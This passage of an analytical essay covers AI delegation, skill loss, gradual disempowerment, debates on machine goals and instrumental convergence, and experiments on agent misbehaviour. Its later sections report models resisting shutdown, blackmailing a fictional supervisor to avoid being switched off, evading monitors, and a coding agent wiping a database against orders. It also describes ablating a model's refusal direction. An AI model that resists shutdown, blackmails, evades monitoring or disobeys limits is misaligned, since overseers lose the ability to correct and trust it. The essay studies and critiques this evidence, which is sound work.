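It is harder to tell whether the code got worse. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is decent evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse. But neither measure would detect undiscovered security holes or code that will be hard to maintain in three years. These are also the problems a company is most likely to leave out when it decides how much review it needs.

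The boiler firm cut back on review because errors had become rare, whereas the company did so because it had more code than its reviewers could read. In effect, each check had become harder to carry out. The result is similar, but it means that people can delegate more to a system than the evidence of its reliability justifies.

Open-source projects, whose code anyone can inspect, show a milder version of this handover. Bodkin and colleagues studied projects from 224 organisations and found that human reviewers wrote about half as many comments per thousand lines of code in mid-2026 as in early 2024. The rate fell to 36% of its old level for changes with signs of AI use and to 46% for the rest. Yet people still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes without signs of AI use. Comment counts can't show whether reviewers are reading less closely or AI tools are fixing small problems before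 anyone else sees the code.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, says he barely looks at raw code any more and thinks his colleagues increasingly depend on AI models "even to perceive the world". Bodkin and colleagues also point out that even when Claude "leads" work at Anthropic, the person who approves the output doesn't have to understand it.

### Outsourced judgement and lost skill

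A reviewer who approves a change without reading it has handed over a small technical decision. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) worries about people letting machines run their lives. He imagines an AI that is much wiser than people and acts in their best interests. Its advice on careers, money and relationships keeps turning out better than their own ideas, so refusing it comes to seem foolish. Eventually they make hardly any decisions, though the AI has never deceived or threatened them. In one of his examples, a self-driving car refuses to take its owner to a friend's birthday party because the roads are wet.

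Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over someone's money and personal affairs. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021, although she performed for much of that time. He argues that no benefit could make up for such a loss of autonomy.

This seems too strong. People hand decisions to surgeons and pilots every day and are usually right to. Krook himself cites a study, co-written by staff of the robotaxi company Waymo, in which the company's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury insurance claims than human drivers. Avoiding injury also helps people keep control over their own lives. The comparison with Spears's conservatorship is also imperfect, because a court imposed it on her, whereas people can ignore a chatbot.

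Krook's better argument is that people who stop making a certain kind of decision may get worse at it. They would then find it harder to stop relying on the machine than they would have at the start, even though they first chose to rely on it freely.

In late 2021, four endoscopy centres in Poland began using AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after the change. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

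If the doctors had lost skill, patients were worse off whenever the AI was unavailable. But the study did not assign patients to the two periods at random, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. Lost skill may not fully explain a fall of a fifth in three months, which is steep for experienced doctors.

There is firmer evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place. Bodkin and colleagues describe randomised experiments in which Shen and Tamkin had developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with AI and some without. Those with AI were worse afterwards at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding bugs, and on average they weren't significantly faster. Reviewers need these abilities, so in a few years a company that trains its junior programmers this way could have nobody able to check the AI's work.

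*Who's in Charge?* (2026), an Anthropic study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. The rate was higher when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Some users sent people close to them messages that Claude had written, then expressed regret with phrases such as "it wasn't me".

One in 1,000 is a low rate, but across a million conversations it could still mean hundreds of people. The study also counted actual harm only when a user mentioned it in the conversation, so it missed anyone who noticed later or never did. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment, so a company that trains its models on user approval could unintentionally encourage the habit of handing over decisions.

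### Why institutions serve people

A person can lose some independence while society still serves people in general, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that society itself could stop serving them. In their account, economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do now partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought. The second reason is easy to miss because it has always been true.

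Someone in a rich country can easily buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas are paid to provide it, and because the customer has wages to spend. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national output, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and people would spend less unless there were large-scale redistribution. Companies would then have less reason to make what people want.

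The same applies to governments. A government funded by taxes on AI companies' profits depends less on its citizens' work and has less to lose by ignoring them. Culture is also constrained, though more loosely. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, highlights the point that cultures have so far had to keep people productive, and therefore alive. Once machines do the work, ways of life that leave people helpless could spread without that constraint.

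Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. Voters might try to protect jobs by law, for example, but companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion. This could happen even if every AI system obeyed its instructions. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning each system with its developer's or user's wishes would not be enough, because the firms and governments giving the orders would be under pressure to use AI in ways that weaken people's position.

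They describe two possible results. In the milder one, people stay comfortable or even get richer, but have less and less say over the economy. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford basic needs. The harsher result takes more steps to reach, because it also requires governments to fail at redistributing enormous wealth, or to stop trying.

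Whether people keep their influence as machines take over their work depends largely on whether they have it only because they are useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in states that still need everyone else's work. Countries that live off oil are a closer precedent, but the evidence from them is mixed. Several Gulf monarchies tax their citizens lightly and give them little say, while Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

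Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People in them slide towards catastrophe with little resistance, whereas history is full of movements, backlashes and reversals. He expects serious social conflict over AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive. Kulveit and colleagues argue that pressure from one part of society would undermine resistance in another, but they give little reason to think that the pressure would always win. Jedlička's objection is a reason to think their outcome less likely, but a society could also do itself great damage fighting over AI.

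### What slows delegation down

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think much of the resistance to handing decisions over to machines will come from ordinary institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a new capability changes little until people build products around it and organisations learn to use them, which can take decades. Factories gained little from electricity until owners redesigned buildings and jobs around electric motors. Law and liability slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect firms to want control over their AI systems, since an uncontrollable system is bad for business. They think more and more human work will consist of directing and supervising machines.

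Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI changes established organisations slowly. The company that He and colleagues studied did not limit its engineers' spending on AI, and its boss demanded results, yet it took ten months to double its output. AI use raised a developer's output by about 44% in codebases created since 2022. In older ones the gain was about 12%, which was too small to distinguish from chance. Most banks, hospitals and government offices have older systems and stricter rules than this company.

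Software development has changed much faster than factories did. In a 2026 survey cited by He et al., more than 70% of developers said they used AI daily. At Anthropic, Claude went from writing almost none of the code to most of it in about 15 months. Some employers have also pushed adoption. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, for example, dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor's more important claim is that firms will keep people in charge because doing so is profitable. The evidence supports this claim less well. As the company's output grew, it kept up by letting work bypass human reviewers, and late in the study it began to let AI approve some changes. Management's target metric measured the extra output but not the loss of review. A company can evidently adopt AI slowly and still lose human oversight quickly.

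Self-driving cars better support the view that liability makes companies careful. After its test car killed a woman in Tempe, Uber suspended testing on public roads, and it sold its self-driving business in 2020. Waymo expanded with a much better safety record. A car crash is visible, investigators can usually find its cause, and the victims can sue a company with money. Liability is effective under those conditions, but much less so when harm appears years later, when it is spread thinly over many people, or when no one can tell which of several thousand unread changes caused it.

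The law also has gaps where one might expect it to be strongest, such as in banking. American regulators have detailed guidance on how banks should test and monitor the models they rely on. Bodkin and colleagues note that the 2026 revision leaves out generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. Banks still have other legal duties, but the omission suggests that regulators can take longer to write rules for a technology than companies take to adopt it.

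So Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about much of the economy for some years, but least right about AI development, where companies adopt new tools quickly and few outsiders can see what nobody has checked. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" for AI companies. Independent auditors would pick pieces of research, either at random or where they suspected a problem, and ask the people responsible to explain the work without AI's help. If nobody could, the company would have to halt any release that depended on the work until someone understood it. The boiler firm faced no such consequence for not understanding its own systems. Random sampling keeps the cost down. If a quarter of a laboratory's projects would fail, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one. No AI company has yet tried the idea.

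## Whether greater intelligence gives a machine goals of its own

A firm that stops checking what a machine does can lose control of it even if the machine has no goals of its own. Many people worry instead that a sufficiently intelligent machine will start pursuing goals nobody gave it. Two pioneers of computing argued about this in the journal *Science* in 1960, when the most impressive learning machine in the world played checkers.

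### What Wiener and Samuel disagreed about

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. People found this belief reassuring because it seemed to mean they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

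The checkers program was his main evidence against it. Such game-playing programs scored each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as the pieces gained and how freely the pieces could move. A learning program also stopped from time to time to review past games, work out which weights best fitted the wins, and adopt them. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, the checkers program could beat the man who had written it. He had chosen the factors but not the final weights, and he could not foresee the program's moves.

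Wiener thought such machines were dangerous because they work faster than people can understand them. If someone programs a bottle factory for maximum output, he wrote, unsold bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learned from war games might win on points while destroying the country it was defending, if the scoring rules left out what the country cared about. Wiener also compared intelligent machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be both clever and obedient, and Wiener believed nobody could have both completely.

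Arthur Samuel of IBM, the programmer who lost to his own program, disagreed with Wiener. His reply appeared that September, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its central passage. He wrote that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are either ones its programmer specified in advance or subsidiary ones it derives from those by following the programmer's rules. Two decades later, Samuel (1981) admitted that computers had become far more powerful than Wiener expected, but still called his fears "largely unjustified".

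Wiener and Samuel were partly arguing about different things. The machines Wiener describes find surprising methods or pursue badly chosen goals too well, but none of them replaces its goal. Samuel's checkers program found its own instrumental goals, but its final goal remained winning, as Samuel had specified. Samuel was therefore right about final goals, and Wiener was right that this is not very reassuring.

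Samuel's account fits modern systems less well. He wrote the aim of winning into his program, whereas a language model gets whatever goals it has from training. The video-game agent that ran to the coin's old position shows that a machine can acquire a goal nobody knowingly gave it. But that agent was very simple, and its behavior doesn't show whether a more intelligent one would have better goals.

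### Can a very intelligent machine have a stupid goal?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The name comes from geometry, where a point can move along one of two perpendicular lines without changing its position on the other. Bostrom therefore denies that anyone can count on an intelligent machine to recognise a pointless or cruel goal and give it up.

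Chess programs show what he means. Such a program looks ahead for positions that it scores highly. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the program will use the same knowledge of chess to search just as skilfully for ways to lose. Even Totschnig, who rejects Bostrom's view for machines with a general understanding of the world, accepts that present machines work like this. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, he notes that someone could program a self-driving car to knock over all the stop signs in an area.

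Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make paper clips. It would turn the Earth, and then everything else it could reach, into paper clips. It might understand that people were horrified, but their horror would change its plans only if it affected the number of paper clips.

The thesis is more modest than this story makes it seem. Bostrom claims only that such a machine is possible, not that anyone is likely to build one or that machines get their goals at random. The words "more or less" also allow for exceptions, such as a thermostat, which is too simple to have the goal of proving a theorem. If the thesis is true, people can't rely on intelligence alone to make a machine good.

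In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Heylighen (2026) argues that the thesis does not apply to language models, because they learn facts and values together from the same texts. A model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly answer with a condemnation, because the people who wrote those texts would have. He thinks that, for the same reason, a model asked to design a very productive paper clip factory would never suggest using human flesh as a raw material.

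This is a good explanation of why chatbots usually seem decent, but it describes how developers happen to make these models, and people can separate the values from the knowledge afterwards. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found that each one's refusal of harmful requests depended on a single pattern in its internal activity. When they removed the pattern, the models complied with harmful requests and lost little of their general ability. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a language model's intelligence and values can't be separated.

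### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that machines would have a good deal in common even if they could have almost any final goal, because some instrumental goals are useful for so many final goals that most capable agents would probably pursue them. Bostrom later restated this argument as the instrumental convergence thesis.

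Self-preservation is the clearest case. Estep quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "you cannot fetch the coffee if you are dead". An agent also has a reason to stop people from changing its final goal, because it would then no longer work towards its present one. Greater intelligence, better technology and more resources would also help with most projects. An agent could pursue all of these without fearing death or enjoying power. For example, a robot might avoid being switched off only because that would stop it from fetching the coffee.

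Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation, and it is optimal if no other policy would earn the agent more reward.

Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. Nobody knows what the agent values, so we can model the values of the four outcomes as independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have zero probability, and each outcome has a 1/4 chance of being the best. Three of the four require the agent to stay on, so there is a 3/4 chance that staying on is optimal. If staying on lets the agent choose among n outcomes, the chance is n/(n + 1), which is 99% for 99 outcomes.

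In this calculation, staying on is usually best only because it leaves more outcomes to choose from, not because the agent wishes to survive. The theorem itself covers larger environments and does not require independent draws. It applies to all the ways of rearranging the values an agent might assign to outcomes. In environments with the right kind of symmetry, most of these arrangements favour policies that keep more options open.

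The result depends heavily on treating all outcomes alike. Suppose the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but training has also taught the agent to value obeying a request to shut down, which adds 0.5 to the value of shutdown. The probability that staying on is best then falls from 75% to about 27%. The result also depends on how one counts outcomes. If the three outcomes of staying on differ only in the colour of some paper clips, and the agent doesn't care about colour, they are really one outcome, and the probability falls from 75% to 50%.

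Turner has cautioned against applying the theorem to trained models. It is about optimal policies, which systems rarely learn in practice. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxed this requirement and got similar results for other ways of making decisions, as long as one can redirect them towards many different goals. But developers reward some kinds of behaviour and penalise others, rather than picking a model's goals at random, so counting the possible goals is little help in predicting which one a particular model will have.

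The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found that the argument is weaker than Bostrom thought, even if a machine's desires are random. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), he used decision theory to work out which choices a perfectly rational agent with random desires would tend to make. He found that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and give it more options later. He found no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as self-preservation or gathering resources. Random desires might be better satisfied in a world without the agent. Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the prediction that superintelligence would end in catastrophe.

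The case for convergence is stronger for some goals than for others. An agent whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible, for as long as possible, can always use another factory. An assistant asked to speed up a website by morning gains little from buying a power station, which would take too long and cost too much. The argument is therefore most worrying for agents with long-term, open-ended goals. People have commercial reasons to build such agents, since a goal like "make this company richer" has no end point.

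A more intelligent machine will find more ways to achieve its final goal, including ways its owners would have forbidden if they had thought of them. Greater intelligence therefore gives the machine new goals, but they are all instrumental, which means they serve a final goal that must come from somewhere else.

### Would a rational agent ever change its final goal?

A machine with goal autonomy would also choose its final goals. Bostrom, Omohundro and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky think a perfectly rational machine would never change them, for a reason Totschnig calls the "finality argument".

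Suppose a machine whose final goal is making paper clips could reprogram itself so that its goal was making staples. It predicts that it will make a million paper clips if it keeps its goal, or five million staples and hardly any paper clips if it changes. It would value the staples after the change, but it has to decide beforehand, when it values only paper clips, so it refuses. It has no higher goal that could justify the change, because making paper clips is its final goal.

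People do change their goals, as when someone leaves politics to spend more time with their family. Defenders of the argument reply that evolution gave people a jumble of competing drives, so they never had one final goal. An engineer could build a machine with a single final goal. Such a machine would keep its goal, which would be terrible if its makers had given it a bad one but wonderful if they had succeeded in giving it the goal of serving humanity.

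Totschnig thinks this argument depends on a false separation between what an agent wants and what it believes. The first problem is working out what a goal means. He borrows a puzzle from the philosopher Steve Petersen: if a machine that makes paper clips has used up all the paper, and no people are left to clip it, are the bent wires it keeps making still paper clips? If the machine concludes that they would not be, it has a reason to stop long before it reaches that point.

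Its makers might not avoid the problem by specifying an exact alloy and shape, because even the definition of a metre refers to light, a vacuum and a second, and those terms depend on theories that could turn out to be wrong. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston. If one of them had left instructions to collect as much phlogiston as possible, a modern chemist would have to either give up or work out what the earlier chemist would have wanted if he had known about oxygen. A machine that learned far more than its makers would face such choices repeatedly. Totschnig argues that it would then, in practice, be deciding its own goal.

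Totschnig is right that nobody can fix a goal forever by choosing the words carefully, but it is less clear that reinterpreting a goal amounts to choosing one. A court that applies an old law about carriages to cars makes a real decision, but it can't decide that the law is about something unrelated. A machine could also try to keep as much of the old goal as its new beliefs allowed. Totschnig accepts that his view of how far the meaning would shift is speculative, so he relies more on a second argument, about whether the machine would consider its goal valid.

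Totschnig argues that a machine with general intelligence would understand what goals are. It would know that people have a reason to pursue a goal only if the goal serves something of value, so it would ask what value its own goal served and drop the goal if it found none. Where it would look for values depends on where values come from, which philosophers have never settled. Values might be part of the objective world, or come from reason, evolution, or each individual's will. Totschnig expects the machine to change its original goal in any of these cases.

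The best reply is that an agent can understand a norm without adopting it. An anthropologist may know which foods a religion forbids, and why believers feel bound by the rule, and still eat those foods. Similarly, a machine could understand that its goal served no recognised value and keep making paper clips. It would stop only if it already cared about having a valid goal. Totschnig treats this concern as part of general intelligence, which Bostrom denies.

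Totschnig could reply that the machine would judge for itself, whereas the anthropologist only reports what other people believe. Some philosophers think that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right is at least somewhat motivated to do it. But even if that is true of moral judgements, a machine might never make any. People also keep many of their aims after learning where they came from. Parents who learn that love for children evolved because it helped to spread genes don't usually love their children any less. So Totschnig has shown that a machine might come to reject its goal, not that it must.

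He concludes that people need not fear a paper clip machine, but that they can't hope for a superhuman servant that stays under their control. The second claim has better support. If nobody can predict what a machine will come to value, nobody can be sure that it will keep serving people, but nobody can rule out that it will settle on something as bad as paper clips either.

The computer scientist Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, found a more practical weakness in the finality argument. An agent that rejects every action it expects to change its goal can still change it by accident, because its predictions are imperfect. To predict everything correctly, it would need a model as complicated as the world. Many AI systems also accept less than the highest expected score, some because they take the first option that is good enough and others because they avoid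 a risk. In some branches of AI, a goal is either achieved or not, so a machine might aim for enough paper clips and then stop.

Dennis also doubts that an agent must be able to change its final goal to count as fully autonomous. A machine that always sought the good of humanity, but took up and dropped projects as it saw fit, would seem autonomous to most people. She adds that if people could give a machine lasting values, it might be both fully autonomous and friendly. That would be a better result than Totschnig expects, but it depends on people specifying their values accurately, which nobody yet knows how to do.

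For now, this debate has little practical bearing, because developers change a model's goals by retraining it and do not need its agreement. The finality argument would become relevant to them if a model had a lasting goal and understood that retraining would remove it, because the model would then have a reason to resist.

### The case that present AI has no goals of its own

Some critics think both sides of this debate assume that machines have final goals to keep or change, which today's systems lack. Estep, who bases his account of succession on this view, says that a language model contains goals as a river contains water. He accepts the argument for instrumental convergence when an agent has a fixed goal, but sees no clear way for a system without one to acquire the drives on Omohundro's list. He allows that a military model ordered to win a battle might have something close to a final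 goal.

Heylighen tries to explain why living things have goals and AI does not. A river that dries up does nothing to find more water, but a thirsty animal will travel a long way to drink. Living things have to keep rebuilding themselves out of food and energy, and they die if they stop. Natural selection removed those that were bad at this and built up layers of mechanisms that help the survivors tell good from bad before a mistake becomes fatal, such as the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. Heylighen thinks all values ultimately come from this need for self-maintenance.

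A language model does not have to keep itself running. Its data centre uses a lot of electricity, but staff keep the power on, and the supply plays no part in the model's calculations. If the power failed, the model would stop. Heylighen therefore says that AI has "acquired preferences" rather than "inherent values", because it has learned to favour some answers over others but nothing is at stake for the system. He doesn't think a robot body would change this, because a robot made of hard, inert parts needs little more than a charged battery. He does not rule out artificial systems that maintain themselves, but he thinks nobody is ready to build one as complex and sensitive as an organism.

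In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde use similar ideas to define agency. They argue that an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, be a source of its own activity, and regulate that activity by norms that arise from its own continued existence. On this view, a chess program has no norms of its own, because losing is bad only for the people who wanted it to win.

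If this is right, goal autonomy and material independence are closely connected, because a machine could have goals of its own only if its survival depended on what it did. Today's AI companies make sure that it does not. This might change if programs copied themselves, varied and competed for computing power, because those best at surviving would become more common. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has warned about this kind of selection. Estep replies that much of what natural selection needs is absent or scarce in today's AI, including large populations of variants that reproduce and die.

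The biological argument reasonably explains where animals' values come from, but it is less convincing as a requirement for having goals. People will die for a cause, or spend years writing a novel that does nothing for their survival. Heylighen could reply that these goals grew out of drives that once helped people's ancestors survive. If so, a goal can keep directing behaviour after it stops serving its original purpose, and a goal that a machine acquired in training might do the same.

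Whether a machine's goal is inherent or acquired makes little difference to the people it could harm. An agent that has learned to pursue high scores can break into a server to get one, even if it gains nothing by succeeding. Heylighen concludes that there is no reason to fear AI will try to dominate people, because nothing in its development would give it a desire for power. But Omohundro's agents seek power because it helps them achieve other goals, so Heylighen needs a separate argument against instrumental convergence.

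He argues that no machine could pursue a single goal flexibly in the real world, because it would have too many possibilities to consider. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces around 4 × 10^88 sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. A paper clip machine trying to remove every obstacle would have to consider termites, rust, earthquakes, software bugs and much else, including how its solutions affected each other. Living things cope because their many values direct their attention to what is relevant, and a machine with only one goal would lack that guidance.

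Chess programs are a counterexample. They have only one goal, winning, and have beaten the best human players for decades while examining only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of moves. They learn which positions to examine, or their programmers specify them. The real world is much harder than chess, and Heylighen is right that nobody could calculate a perfect plan for it. But a machine could do harm with an imperfect plan if it was better than the plans of the people trying to stop it, who can't consider every possibility either.

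### Do more capable models have more coherent preferences?

Researchers can test part of this question. If intelligence tends to produce goals, more capable models should have more consistent preferences, and those preferences should guide more of what the models do. The evidence so far is mixed, partly because different studies measure different things.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found the clearest sign that language models' preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable. The researchers repeatedly asked models to choose between two outcomes from a list that ranged from sums of money to political events. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores for the outcomes can match its preferences. In the most capable models such cycles were rare, and giving each outcome a single score predicted their answers well. These models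 also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average of the values of its possible outcomes, as decision theory recommends.

The researchers also calculated how many lives in one country a model would exchange for lives in another, and found that GPT-4o valued American lives well below those in several other countries. Presumably nobody at OpenAI intended this, so the result is further evidence against Samuel's claim that a machine's intentions all trace back to its programmer's.

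It is harder to tell whether these preferences amount to goals. The models had to pick one of two answers, and a better model may just be better at answering as one consistent person would. When answering more open questions, larger models did more often choose the outcomes they had rated highly. But picking an outcome in a reply takes no effort, so it doesn't show that a model would keep working towards that outcome when circumstances change, as an agent with a goal would.

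*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examined how models fail. The researchers ran models many times on the same problems, including science questions and coding tasks, and divided their error into bias, which is consistent across runs, and variance, which is random. They defined incoherence as the share of a model's error that came from variance. A machine competently pursuing the wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time.

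The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their failures became. Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard ones they were often no better than smaller models, and sometimes worse. The researchers therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

This is useful evidence against the idea that capability automatically turns a model into a single-minded planner. But incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when both bias and variance fall. If an old model has 60 units of bias and 40 of variance, and a new one has 4 of bias and 6 of variance, incoherence has risen from 40% to 60%, even though the new model has a tenth of the error and behaves more consistently. Agents also complete much longer tasks than they used to, which would be unlikely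 if their behaviour were becoming increasingly erratic. And if a model succeeded every time at something its developers had failed to forbid, that might not be counted as an error.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of what models do when left free. In a computer game, players acted as apprentice alchemists. On each turn, they chose one of six potions to brew and tried to guess its recipe, a sequence of either two or four ingredients. Some recipes contained clues to others. After a short practice, players had 144 turns to pursue whichever potions they liked, then took a surprise test on all six. The 175 human players got no extra reward for learning the recipes.

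People usually explored, learned one recipe after another and then went back over them, though they differed a lot from each other. They brewed the right potion on 40% of their free turns and 64% of the time in the surprise test. GPT-5 and the open model Qwen3 32B did better than people during the free turns but much worse in the test, because they had found something that worked and kept repeating it. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to human behaviour and got nearly everything right in the test, but its 50 runs were much more alike than 50 people would have been. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to act like human participants, made little difference overall.

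Molinaro and colleagues describe the repetition as a sign of "reward hacking". That seems harsh, since the models were free to choose and nobody had told them to learn every recipe. A better reading is that most of these models had little of the curiosity that led people to try a harder potion when an easy one already worked. Some of their choices did not look like preferences, since most models tended to pick whichever potion was listed first, which people did not do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly at the potions but improved considerably when the same puzzle was about acrobatic moves.

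The models date from 2025, and newer ones might choose differently, although the conclusions held when GPT-5.4 played the same on-screen version as the human players. The experiment also tested a narrow kind of freedom. A person wrote the game, listed the six potions and told the model to pick one, so the model never had to come up with a goal itself.

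## What AI agents have done against their instructions

Unlike the models in the potion game, agents at work are often able to do damage and disobey orders, because people give them passwords, email accounts and access to company databases, along with rules about what to leave alone. Since 2025, researchers have built many simulations to find out when agents ignore such rules, and in 2026 some agents broke into real companies' systems. How worrying this is depends on what else would have to happen before people lost control.

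### What loss of control requires

The active loss of control that Bengio and colleagues describe requires capability, propensity and opportunity, all three at once. To escape its owner, the overnight coding assistant would have to be able to plan over long periods, hide what it was doing and keep running when people tried to stop it. It would also need a propensity to use those capabilities against people's wishes, either because someone had told it to or because training had left it misaligned. Its opportunity would depend on where people deployed it, including how critical the surrounding systems were, what it could reach, and what it had permission to do, such as run code or spend money. A model that was harmless as a customer service chatbot could be dangerous as the administrator of a power grid.

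Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) quantify a similar idea in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They used 29 tasks to score 13 models on misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and the ability to evade monitoring, then multiplied the three scores, so one low score pulls down the result. A model with scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 gets 0.064, while a model with 0.5 on each gets 0.125, even though its average is lower.

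The researchers then tested the models in 400 simulated cases. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved a harmful objective and a second model, acting as monitor, missed it. Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini failed more often, which the researchers attribute to a difference in evading monitoring.

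This correlation is less impressive than it looks. The researchers built each case from a motive, a capability and a form of evasion that their score already covers, so they were partly checking whether models behave alike in similar tests. For individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57, which accounts for only about a third of the variation. All three factors are properties of the model, so a company can't use the score to predict what would happen if it gave the model more permissions. The study does support the claim that capability alone doesn't determine the risk.

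### Degrees of losing control

People use "loss of control" for anything from an agent that cheats on a test to the end of humanity. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, found that even official definitions disagree. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which arguably covers the cheating agent. The definition in the first International AI Safety Report applies only when people have no clear path to regaining control, which excludes the cheating agent.

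Stix and her co-authors at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research propose three degrees of loss of control. A deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. A strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They put the line between the first two at about $1.4 billion in damage, a figure adapted from a threshold the American government has used for national emergencies. They mention a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after being told not to change anything. That would be a deviation, since people regained control easily.

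These categories are useful, but the evidence behind them is thin. Stix and colleagues found 40 relevant scenarios in 130 publications, and only 12 had enough detail to estimate the damage. They meant to rate severity and persistence (how hard it would be to stop the harm) separately, but they used the same dollar estimate for both. An agent that nobody could remove from a network would therefore score low on both if it had done little damage so far. Persistence should be measured separately because it determines whether people can still correct a mistake.

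### The shutdown and blackmail experiments

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the model saw a notice that requesting the next problem would trigger a script to shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

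Telling the models to comply with shutdown requests reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the researchers told the model that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the models were probably confused about their orders. The models had originally been instructed to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent this. When the researchers explained to three leading models how to let the shutdown happen, all three complied. They also complied when told they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which should have made a model trying to survive resist more.

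Thorstad concludes that the experiment is weak evidence that AI would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. It involved a single task with no serious harm at stake, and after a plain instruction to comply, most of the remaining resistance came from one model. He is right that it doesn't demonstrate a will to survive. But the DeepMind reply is less reassuring about control, because people who use agents can't foresee every conflict between their instructions and say in advance which instruction takes priority. When the priority wasn't stated, the most capable models did worst.

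In an Anthropic experiment, researchers gave a model access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5pm. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

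The researchers had designed the situation to provoke misbehaviour, so these rates are weak evidence of how often an office assistant would blackmail anyone. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reports no such behaviour in real deployments at that time. But the paper also reports that Claude misbehaved more when it said the situation was real than when it said it was in a test, which makes the blackmail harder to dismiss as role-play in an obvious test.

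### How later models behaved

Newer Claude models no longer blackmail anyone in this experiment. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic says they have scored perfectly on its agentic misalignment tests since Claude Haiku 4.5, after the company changed its training data and methods. Anthropic still considers the problem unsolved.

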